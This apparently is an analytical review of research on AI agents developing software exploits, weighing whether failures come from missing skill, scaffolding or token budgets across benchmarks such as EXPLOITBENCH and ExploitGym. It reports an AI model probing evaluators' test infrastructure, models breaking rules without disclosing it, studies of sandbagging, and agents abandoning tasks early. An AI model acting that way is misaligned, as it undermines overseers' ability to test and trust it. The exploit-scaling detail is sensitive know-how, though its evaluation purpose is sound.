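Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8. It also fell from 40 to 29 on the easy step of reaching the repaired lines of code, and a few messages in the middle of a run seem unlikely to have made it so much worse at that. Lee and Brumley report that connection failures, which ended runs early, were about three times as common for Gemini in this arm. These failures probably explain much of the drop, so Gemini's result is poor evidence that coaching harms a model.

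GPT-5.5's gain is hard to assign to one cause because the three nudges do different things and Lee and Brumley report only their combined effect. The voluntary nudge gives the model no new tool or fact, so it tests whether stopping early had hidden some of the model's ability. The stuck nudge may raise a score without improving the agent, since a model gets no credit for a primitive it has built but never submitted. The wrap-up nudge may discourage a model from attempting the final stage. That would fit the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached general primitives on more bugs when coached but code execution on fewer (16 instead of 18), though a difference of two bugs could easily be chance.

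The remaining arm, run only with GPT-5.5, replaced the bare runner with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The table gives the number of the 41 bugs on which GPT-5.5 reached each stage.

| Scaffolding | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare runner | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Bare runner with coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
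| Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Codex came close to the coached result for engine-level primitives without any nudges, even though it let GPT-5.5 stop early, which Lee and Brumley say shortened the runs. Keeping the model going therefore wasn't the only way to get the improvement. They credit Codex's prompts and context management. If they are right, the bare runner kept GPT-5.5 from building about a third of the engine-level primitives it was capable of, and not for lack of tokens, since the Codex runs cost about a fifth as much.

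GPT-5.5 also achieved its only code execution with Codex, in a run that took 165 turns and cost $17.80. Without Codex, the model had stopped one step short on the same bug, so Lee and Brumley describe the gain as small and compare it with Mythos's 18 successes with no added scaffolding.

Their comparison is fair for the upper rungs, where neither coaching nor Codex helped GPT-5.5 escape the sandbox more often. For the lower rungs, their conclusion that scaffolding adds little seems too strong. A rise from 13 bugs to 20 or more is larger than the difference between most neighbouring models in the main arm, and GPT-5.5's rank by engine-level primitives would depend on the runner.

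### Taking the tools away again

If an agent fails because it can't see into a running program, removing its debugger should make it fail more often. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 exploitable bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent received the patch for each bug and had to make the kernel crash. It succeeded on 47% of the bugs in one configuration and 56% in another.

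Removing the debugger left the lower figure unchanged and cut the higher one by one point. The agents had used the debugger regularly, setting breakpoints in about 60 of the 100 cases, but mostly to confirm what they already believed. When an agent had misunderstood the bug, using the debugger rarely corrected the misunderstanding. Removing specialised command-line utilities also made no statistically significant difference, because the agents wrote their own code for the same operations and read more of the kernel's source.

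Removing the developers' written explanation of each patch cut success from 47% to 36% in one comparison and from 56% to 39% in another. This partly supports the scaffolding account, because the same model did better with more information in its context. But the explanations described what was wrong with the code, which an agent could in principle have worked out by reading it. *Patch-to-PoC* also examined 13 bugs that no configuration triggered, and traced eight of the failures to a wrong or incomplete analysis of the bug.

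The result may not apply to the later rungs, where the agent depends more on the state of memory and a debugger is more likely to matter. *DebugHarness* (2026), which describes a system for repairing software rather than exploiting it, reports that debugging the running program gave the system a significant advantage in locating and fixing complex memory-safety bugs.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to full exploitation. Its scaffolding has three stages: understanding the bug, finding primitives, and assembling the exploit. At each stage, a planning agent proposes up to three routes, several other agents try them in parallel, and a controlling agent accepts progress only if the running program provides evidence of it. The agents share notes on verified facts and failed routes, and they receive expert knowledge relevant to the current stage.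 The researchers ran this system on 40 *ExploitGym* tasks with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved (of 40) | Tokens (millions) | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 30 | 19.6 | 1 h 59 min |
| Without shared notes | 28 | 22.9 | 3 h 30 min |
| Without stages | 24 | 31.2 | 3 h 6 min |
| Without expert knowledge | 24 | 36.5 | 2 h 23 min |
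| Without parallel routes | 18 | 33.7 | 2 h 8 min |

Agents that lost their notes took much longer and solved two fewer tasks, a gap that could be luck. This fits the idea that an agent can usually recover lost information by repeating the work. Parallel routes made the largest difference, but it is unclear how far this supports the scaffolding account, because trying three routes at once is much like making three attempts. The gain did not come simply from using more tokens, since the version without parallel routes used 72% more.

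Wang, Guo and colleagues also compare their system with published results for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same models. With the older GLM-5.2, their system exploited the intended bug on 79 tasks and Claude Code on 39. The success rates are not comparable, because the team's security experts chose the 225 of 869 tasks that their system attempted. But attempting the remaining tasks could not have lowered their system's count, which is already about twice Claude Code's. Some of the difference may come from the time limit, which was eight hours for their system and six for Claude Code.

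This is the best evidence that scaffolding alone can greatly increase the number of finished exploits. It does not show that scaffolding lets a weaker model escape V8's sandbox, because *ExploitGym* runs with such defences off by default. Lee and Brumley consider its V8 tasks roughly equivalent to their own engine-level primitives.

### When the scaffolding contains the skill

People who blame missing skill can fairly reply that experts wrote the scaffolding and may have put into it the ability that the model lacks. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* is clearly open to this objection. Wang, Guo and colleagues modelled its stages on how human specialists work, and the agents solved six fewer tasks without the written expert knowledge. Fujiwara and colleagues saw an agent try to run code before it had obtained a memory address. An agent is less likely to make this mistake if it has to establish its primitives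 before it assembles the exploit, but then a person has done that part of the planning for it.

The strength of the reply depends on the kind of help. A guide that an expert writes once and uses on hundreds of bugs cannot describe the memory layout of any particular one, so the model still has to work out the layout itself. If it succeeds with the guide, it probably failed before because it lacked knowledge or a plan, and the narrow claim that it cannot track memory is wrong for those bugs. The six tasks that depended on expert knowledge are therefore mild evidence against the narrow claim, although the same team selected the tasks and built the system, so the knowledge may suit those tasks unusually well.

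*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that was working on a Linux kernel exploit for a Google reward programme. The agent tried published techniques that did not suit the bug, because the kernel kept the objects they relied on in a separate part of memory. It discovered each mismatch only when something went wrong, whereas a trained expert could have ruled those techniques out in advance. After the researchers explained the state of the allocator and told it which kind of object to use, the agent switched to a suitable approach, and the finished exploit won the reward. Because the researchers supplied the memory tracking, this success is not evidence that the agent could have built the exploit unaided. A tool that displayed where the kernel kept each kind of object might have shown the agent that the objects were stored separately, but the agent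 would still have had to understand why that mattered.

A tool can also supply the whole answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of contest challenges in which web search raised an agent's success from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the winning answers came from published solutions. In the paper's own review of 1,435 attempts at such challenges, 62% to 87% of correct answers had a demonstrated exploit behind them, depending on the benchmark. When a change of tools nearly doubles a score, evaluators therefore need to check how the agent got its answers. GPT-5.5's gains with coaching and Codex are less likely than most to have this problem, because EXPLOITBENCH credits a primitive only if it works on fresh random values.

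## The case that attempts and tokens run out too soon

An agent with good tools can still fail because its runs are too short or because it gets too few of them. Longer runs may help with a bug when extra attempts don't, and the reverse is also possible. Published tests leave little doubt that larger budgets of tokens or attempts raise scores on security tasks in general. There is less evidence on whether they help agents turn a crash into a controlled primitive, and some models gain almost nothing from a larger budget.

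### Counting attempts

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of exploiting a certain bug in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so the relevant figure for anyone who can make a hundred attempts is 87%.

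The formula also shows that a few failures prove little. After *n* failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which *n* straight failures would occur 5% of the time.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible *p* (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 149 | 2% |

EXPLOITBENCH gave each model three runs per bug in each arm, and ExploitGym gave one. At 95% confidence, three failures in three runs can't rule out that an agent succeeds more than half the time. Ruling out a 2% success rate takes 149 straight failures, far more runs than evaluators usually do.

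Pooling the bugs gives a tighter limit on the chance of success per run. GPT-5.5 had 123 runs on EXPLOITBENCH's 41 bugs with the bare runner and never achieved arbitrary code execution, so its average chance per run was probably below 2.4%. Its chance on any one bug could still be much higher.

Putting an average into the formula is also a mistake. Suppose an agent tries each of 50 bugs once and exploits one, for a success rate of 2%. If it has a 2% chance on every bug, it would exploit about 43 of them given a hundred attempts at each. If it always exploits the same easy bug and has no chance on the other 49, it would still exploit only one. A single pass over the bugs gives the same score in both cases, so only repeated passes can show whether the agent succeeds on different bugs each time.

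Attempts can also fail for the same reason, because they share a model, a prompt and a test set-up. A misleading hint or a broken debugger spoils all of them. If the evaluator has set the model's randomness very low, ten runs may be nearly identical and worth little more than one. Extra attempts then help less than the formula predicts, and a series of failures is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

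On easier tasks, at least, the outcome often varies from run to run. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI institutes and government offices from several countries tested two unnamed models, with ten attempts per task. On Intercode, a set of 79 fairly easy contest challenges, one model solved 39 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 45. With only one attempt per task, the testers would have misjudged the models on many of these tasks.

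### How longer runs change the odds

A longer run changes *p* itself. Write *p*(*L*) for the chance of success in a run of at most *L* tokens. An evaluator with *B* tokens in total can pay for *B*/*L* such runs, and as long as success remains unlikely, their combined chance is roughly

*B* × *p*(*L*) / *L*

The best run length is therefore the one with the highest chance of success per token. If an exploit needs 20 million tokens of work in a single run, *p*(*L*) is close to zero below that length, and shorter runs would be wasted no matter how many there were. Many short runs do better than one long one when success depends mostly on a good opening guess.

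The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each measured how success rises with run length on part of their own private sets of security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models dated from November 2025 and earlier, and the scaffolding condensed older context so that the models could keep working.

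Both older and newer models improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual limits. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have made those tasks seem beyond their ability.

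According to AISI, extra budget used to make little difference because earlier models lost track of state and recovered badly from mistakes. This arguably supports the missing-skill account, since it implies that using a large budget is itself a skill. AISI compared old and new models with the same type of scaffolding, but says it cannot determine precisely how much of the change came from the models and how much from the scaffolding.

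The larger budgets were not expensive. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular suggests judging a run length by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On hard tasks, this cost is very high for short runs because almost none succeed. It falls as the allowed length increases, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake.

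### What AISI found with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) combines AISI's security results with new runs on five benchmarks from other fields. The security results cover ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 contest challenges. Each model attempted each challenge five times with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at that limit.

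McFadyen and colleagues call a model "still improving" if, over the last doubling of the budget, its success rate rose at a pace of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. This threshold is low, since a rise of 0.3 points over that doubling is enough, and two late successes in a model's 355 runs would produce it. The fact that 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens is therefore better evidence that models can do more than small budgets show.

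The paper also reports separately how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of its five runs and how reliably it solves them. On the contest challenges, newer models did better on both measures and used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. All the models had the same token limit, so the limit can't explain the difference between generations. Larger budgets raise every model's score, but a better model still scores higher at any given budget.

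The effect of a token limit is clearest in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, none completed it on fewer than 30 million, and three were still making gains at the limit. The other two levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

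AISI also reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The trend holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. If it also holds for exploits, which AISI has not shown, an exploit that takes a specialist a week would need far more tokens than any of these tests allowed. But the trend is based only on tasks that some agent solved, so it doesn't show that every task can be solved with enough tokens.

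These effects also change estimates of how capable the best models are. AISI estimates how long a human would need for the security tasks that a leading model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raises this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a fixed small budget makes progress look slower than it is.

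The benefit of splitting a fixed budget into several short runs depended on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long on the five benchmarks outside security. On two question-answering benchmarks, the ten short runs raised average scores by 19 and 28 percentage points. On three benchmarks where the agent uses tools and builds on its earlier work, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Some of the newest models did worse with short runs. Building an exploit is much more like the tool-using tasks, so a few long runs are probably the better use of a limited budget, but the study did not test this on exploits.

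The security tasks are only loosely related to memory corruption. The contest challenges include web attacks, cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, while The Last Ones mostly involves moving through a network. A model might improve a great deal on these tasks with 50 million tokens and still get no further than the third rung of the exploitation ladder.

### Six hours on ExploitGym

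*ExploitGym* directly measures the later stages of exploitation. Of its 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs such as media and encryption software, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and must produce an exploit that runs unauthorised code. By default, the agent does not get the developers' patch, and the main mitigations are turned off.

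To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running such code. A separate AI agent then reads the record of the run to check whether the exploit used the intended bug. Mythos retrieved the string on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but both often did so through a different bug they had found.

Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per bug, using a standard coding agent. The table counts only exploits of the intended bug.

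| Model | Bugs exploited (of 898) | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Mean minutes per task | Mean model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102 | 289 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 70 | 375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 104 | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 76 | 175 |
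| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118 | 246 |

When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the mitigations on, Mythos still exploited 45 of its 157 bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 21 of its 120.

The last column counts against the explanation that budgets run out too soon. Opus 4.6 kept working, making almost as many calls per task as Mythos, but exploited only about a tenth as many bugs. Opus 4.7 often stopped early, so its low score may have another cause.

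Wang and colleagues then raised the limit to six hours for Mythos and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 exploited roughly 15 bugs in the first 30 minutes and added almost none in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos was still adding exploits well after two hours and reached no clear plateau. The two-hour limit therefore considerably understated what Mythos could do in a single run, but made almost no difference for Opus 4.6.

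Opus 4.6 might still have benefited from fresh attempts. It succeeded on 15 tasks, or 1.7% of them. If it had a 1.7% chance on every bug, a hundred attempts at each would exploit about 81% of them. If it exploited the 15 easiest bugs and had no chance on the rest, a hundred attempts would add nothing. The second case is surely closer to the truth, since the bugs vary so much in difficulty, but one attempt per bug isn't enough to measure how much closer.

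The paper's overlap counts give a rough idea of what the longer runs added. All the models together exploited 190 different bugs in two hours, and 239 when the six-hour runs are included. Mythos must account for most of the 49 additional bugs, because Opus 4.6 exploited so few. If the six-hour runs were new attempts, some of the gain came from having a second try, and the paper does not separate that from the effect of the extra time.

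It is also unclear how often the two-hour limit ended a run. Wang and colleagues write that 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos's timed out, but the Mythos figure fits poorly with the mean times they report. If only 24% of its runs lasted the full 120 minutes, its other failed runs must have averaged about 109 minutes, stopping just short of the limit for some other reason. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a believable 39 minutes.

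If Mythos's other failures were also that short, about three-quarters of its runs must have timed out. Swapping the two percentages does not solve the problem. Unless the mean times are wrong, the limit probably cut Mythos off much more often than the paper states. That would also fit the progress Mythos made after two hours.

OpenAI's tests on new V8 bugs had a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate roughly doubled when fewer of its runs hit a limit.

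### Reaching the limit is not proof of needing more

Raising the token limit may not help, even when most failed runs end by reaching it. The joint exercise by government institutes tested this on Cybench, a set of about 40 professional-level contest challenges. One of its two models reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate, and most of the benefit from extra tokens came before 1 million.

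Seah and colleagues conclude that this model was working inefficiently and would have wasted a larger budget too. The other model reached the limit on only 19% of its failed attempts, because it usually ended them much earlier. So evaluators can't tell from how runs end whether the budget was too small. This also weakens Lee and Brumley's argument, because runs that ended before turn 300 don't show that the budget was sufficient.

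The result is good evidence about that model between 2.5 and 5 million tokens, but weaker evidence about token budgets in general. AISI's larger tests went to 50 million tokens, and doubling the budget once should bring only a small gain even if success rises steadily as the budget grows. The models in the exercise are unnamed and may belong to the older generation that AISI also found to level off early.

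*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), a later study of cost, found a more mixed result on Cybench. It ran agents three times on each of 39 challenges, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per run, and then counted how many of the finished runs had succeeded before reaching $0.80.

The larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 55.6% to 74.4% and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash, which is much cheaper per token, from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%. DeepSeek v4 Pro's rate did not change, but its runs had a limit of $0.75, so none of them could use the budget above $0.80.

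GPT-5.5's small gain is poor evidence that it can't benefit from a larger budget, because it had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80. By the study's counts, all seven of its remaining failures were refusals, which more money would probably not fix.

DeepSeek v4 Flash is the better example of how running out of attempts and tokens can limit an agent. It made 145 tool calls per run on average, against 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving some challenges after more than 800 calls. With enough calls it overtook Opus 4.8, which suggests that on these challenges, taking many steps can partly make up for weaker individual steps.

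Kassianik and colleagues did not tell the agents how much they could spend, so counting only the first $0.80 of a finished run gives a fair estimate of what a hidden $0.80 limit would have done. But an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently. The Cybench runs also provide no evidence about spending beyond $2.10, about a hundredth of the average cost of a Mythos run on EXPLOITBENCH.

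### Exploit development as search

Security researcher Sean Heelan takes the budget account furthest in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). He argues that exploit development is becoming a search problem, in which an agent tries possible solutions until one works. The number of exploits an organisation can produce would then depend much more on how many tokens it can buy than on how many skilled people it employs.

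Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and had them exploit a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, in six scenarios with different goals and mitigations. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run for Opus 4.5. Together the agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two.

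Both agents turned the bug into a general primitive that could read and change data anywhere in the process's memory. No exploit for the bug had been published, so they had to develop the primitive from the source code, a debugger, and trial and error. That task is much closer to the disputed step than a cryptography contest challenge is.

The hardest scenario also supports the budget explanation. A limit of 30 million tokens was enough for every other scenario, but GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours to finish this one. That run cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. As he made the tasks harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he writes that he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models.

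The experiment covers only one bug, though, and Heelan does not report how success changed with the number of tokens across repeated runs. He also stresses that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do, and did not discover general ways to defeat them.

Heelan's argument depends partly on the agent having a fast, accurate way to check its solutions without a person. Exploits suit this well because a program can test whether one performs the forbidden action. Without such a check, someone would have to sort through the possible exploits from a hundred attempts.

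The other condition is that the model has enough baseline ability to interpret what it sees and choose steps that move the search forward. Without that ability, extra tokens only produce more aimless steps, so the missing-skill account is right on an important point. Heelan thinks Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had enough ability for QuickJS, but he does not assume the same for V8 or Firefox.

The *ExploitGym* results suggest he was right to be careful. Opus 4.5 did well on QuickJS, but the newer Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour on a broader set of targets. The necessary baseline evidently depends on the target as well as the model, so an evaluator cannot assume that a search that worked on a small interpreter will work on a browser engine.

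To find out, Heelan wants AI developers to run their agents on previously unknown bugs in hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens the agents used and how many exploits they produced. He would welcome the figures even if the agents produced no exploits, as long as they had used a very large number of tokens.

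## Failures that none of the three accounts explains

In some *ExploitGym* runs, the agent didn't try to exploit the bug, the bug wasn't exploitable, or the grader wouldn't have counted a success. People who compare missing skill, weak scaffolding and small budgets usually assume that none of these problems occurred. Evaluators need to set the affected runs aside before making that comparison, because those runs provide little evidence about the model's skill, tools or budget.

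### Refusals

Wang and colleagues ran *ExploitGym* under programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their safety filters for approved security researchers. Even without the filters, a model's training can lead it to refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

These refusals barely affect the comparison between models. If GPT-5.4 had attempted the 36 tasks it refused and succeeded as often as it did on the rest, it would have added about two exploits to its 54. Even if it had succeeded on all 36, its total would have been 90, well below GPT-5.5's 120.

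The filters have a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the agent made any tool calls. The model had exploited 120 bugs without the filters, but a tester with ordinary access and an ordinary prompt would have given it a score of zero.

### Early surrender

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after judging the bug unexploitable. Opus 4.7 ended so many runs early that Wang and colleagues ran it below its highest reasoning setting. It averaged 14 minutes per task but 22 minutes on successful runs, so it typically spent less time on the bugs it failed to exploit than on those it exploited. Every other model in the test spent more time on the bugs it failed to exploit.

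This could be a habit that a different prompt would change. Opus 4.6, the previous version, worked for over an hour on the average task and exploited twice as many bugs, and it would be odd if the newer model had lost half its skill. Small changes to a prompt can make a model give up early. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on contest challenges with three prompts that differed only in what they said about cheating. Under one prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages, often without calling a tool. It attempted the challenges under the other two.

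Opus 4.7 also did much better on EXPLOITBENCH, where the prompt included an instruction not to give up, than on *ExploitGym*. It built engine-level primitives on 12 of 41 EXPLOITBENCH bugs (29%) but exploited only 3 of *ExploitGym*'s 185 V8 bugs (under 2%), a task that Lee and Brumley consider roughly equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% on EXPLOITBENCH to 1% on *ExploitGym*, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 32% to 15%. The comparison is rough, because EXPLOITBENCH also supplied the patch and allowed three runs, and harder tasks tend to lower weaker models' scores most.

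Early surrender can also plausibly be attributed to a lack of skill, because exploit developers need to be able to judge whether a bug is exploitable. An agent that sees no way to turn a bug into a primitive has a sensible reason to stop, but a more skilled agent might have found a way. When the coached runner on EXPLOITBENCH prompted Opus 4.7 to continue after it stopped, the model built engine-level primitives on the same number of bugs as it did without coaching.

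One *ExploitGym* run shows how much can depend on this judgment. GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed only a special debugging build of V8. In the ordinary build, it produced a harmless error message, so an agent could easily have dismissed the bug. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause, found another input that gave it improper access to memory, and then ran its own code with the main mitigations off.

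But judging a bug unexploitable and ending the run are separate decisions. In a few *ExploitGym* runs, the agent gave up on the assigned bug and then searched the program for a different one. Opus 4.7's short runs are probably due at least in part to a habit of quitting, since 14 minutes leaves little time to test a verdict on a difficult bug. Some of the kernel tasks come from a Google programme that collects working exploits, so a verdict of "unexploitable" on one of those is a mistake. Counting such verdicts would give a first estimate of how many of Opus 4.7's verdicts were wrong.

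### METR's test of spurious and real failures

METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to separate spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious only if a little training, a bug fix or a change to the scaffolding would remove it and the same fix would work on nearly all tasks. A third category, "tradeoffs", covers failures with an easy fix for one kind of task that might cause problems on another. Under the guidelines, evaluators should correct spurious failures, or count those runs as successes, and leave the remaining real failures in the score.

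Refusals are clearly spurious by this definition, but giving up early is harder to classify. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept as real, and abandoning a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. Opus 4.7's behaviour could be any of these, depending on why it stopped.

The guidelines suggest two signs that a failure comes from a spurious habit: the mistakes mostly go in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise could spot them. Opus 4.7's failure seems to show the first sign, because the model repeatedly erred towards stopping, but it doesn't show the second, because only an expert could say whether a particular V8 bug was exploitable.

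METR acknowledged that it had not confirmed these categories by experiment. It later ran a small test with GPT-4o on 77 general tasks, a few of them in security. METR sorted 152 failed runs by their most important mistake and classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point in each, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten then succeeded.

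So some failures that look spurious do disappear when somebody corrects them. The test is weaker evidence for the distinction between spurious and "real" failures, because METR did not give a matching group of "real" failures the same help, and some of those might have succeeded too. The agents also got a second chance from the middle of a run, which might have let a few runs succeed even if nobody had screened their actions.

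### Success by another route

*ExploitGym* counts only exploits of the assigned bug, so an agent that runs its own code through a different bug fails the task. Claude Mythos Preview failed this way in 69 of the 226 runs in which it captured the secret string, GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210, and Opus 4.6 in 21 of 36.

In most of the cases Wang and colleagues describe, the agent came across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked elsewhere. Either way, the agent produced a working exploit, so the run is poor evidence that it lacks the skill to build one. It may still have been unable to exploit the assigned bug, especially if it had given up on it.

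Mythos leads GPT-5.5 by 37 exploits if only exploits of the assigned bug count, but by 16 if exploits of any bug count. The stricter rule is reasonable for a controlled comparison, since otherwise each model can pick its own task. The higher counts under the looser rule also matter for judging whether a model can break into software.

The AI judges that decide which bug an agent exploited sometimes make mistakes. In a check against human experts on 58 runs, a judge based on GPT-5.5 was right every time, while one based on Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated bugs. Only the Opus 4.6 judge scored the runs by Mythos and Opus 4.6, so the official counts for those two models may be slightly too high.

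### Tasks that may be impossible

Some of *ExploitGym*'s 898 bugs may not be exploitable, since many come from fuzzers and Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every one. Agents exploited 239 of the bugs across all runs, and it is unknown how many of the other 659 could have been exploited under the test conditions.

This leaves a wide range for each model's success rate on the tasks that were possible. Mythos exploited 157 bugs in two hours, a success rate of 17% if every task was possible and 66% if only the 239 were. The true figure is probably well below 66%, because some tasks that every agent failed must have been possible. For example, the kernel tasks include bugs with known exploits, yet the best agent exploited only 22 of 193.

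Impossible tasks count equally against every model, so they can't explain why Mythos beat Opus 4.6. But they can make a larger budget look useless. An agent that stops improving after several hours may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may have exploited nearly everything exploitable. Only the first explanation is plausible for Opus 4.6, which levelled off at about 15 exploits.

Testers can also make a task impossible by accident. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a misconfigured security test that no model could have solved. The model being tested set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. If it had failed without setting off an alert, testers could easily have mistaken the run for an ordinary failure.

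### What transcripts can and cannot prove

Refusals and surrenders don't show up in a success rate, so evaluators have to look for them in the transcripts. For example, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) covers 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 contest challenges. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

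One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same apology and refusal, mostly typed into the tool for submitting answers. Anyone looking only at transcript length would mistake these refusals for persistent attempts to solve the task.

Other models stopped more gradually, in what AISI calls soft refusals. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. On ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the older models contained such statements. The newest model from each developer almost never made them, so this behaviour may be less common now, although Opus 4.7 is a clear exception on *ExploitGym*.

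AISI could not say whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems, because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened under different conditions. For example, AISI's scaffolding sent a message asking the model to continue whenever it replied without calling a tool. Models that resigned therefore received many of these messages, which filled their context and may have made them perform worse. The transcripts would look much the same whether the resignations led to the poor performance or the models resigned because they were already stuck.

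A model's stated reasons don't reliably show why it failed either. In its work on cheating, AISI found that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and did not reliably disclose it when asked. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the rule-breaking action, because it sets how much to write at each step. When the same model writes that a bug is unexploitable and stops, that judgement may be why it stopped, or it may have been about to stop anyway.

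Transcripts are still very useful for deciding which experiment to run. If many of them end with the agent giving up, evaluators can change the prompt and rerun the tasks, or go back to the point where the agent gave up and continue from there, as METR did with GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a serious problem for safety testing because the result would look like missing skill. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models selectively underperformed when researchers told them to, and some models did so without being told to during tests of scheming.

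There is little evidence that models deliberately underperform in ordinary test runs. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), researchers searched existing runs on software and research tasks for unprompted sandbagging and found none. They did find 32 runs in which a model gave up with ample resources left, but they caution that a model may do this for harmless reasons.

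That is only weak evidence about exploit development. The tasks were different, the models are now at least a year old, and METR notes that some sandbagging would not show up in a transcript. When its researchers told a model to underperform, automated monitors could often detect it, but mainly by reading the model's private reasoning, so a model that kept its intention out of that reasoning would be much harder to catch.

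On multiple-choice tests, a score well below chance can reveal sandbagging, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. This check doesn't work for exploit tasks, because random guessing almost never succeeds, so a score can't be noticeably below chance.

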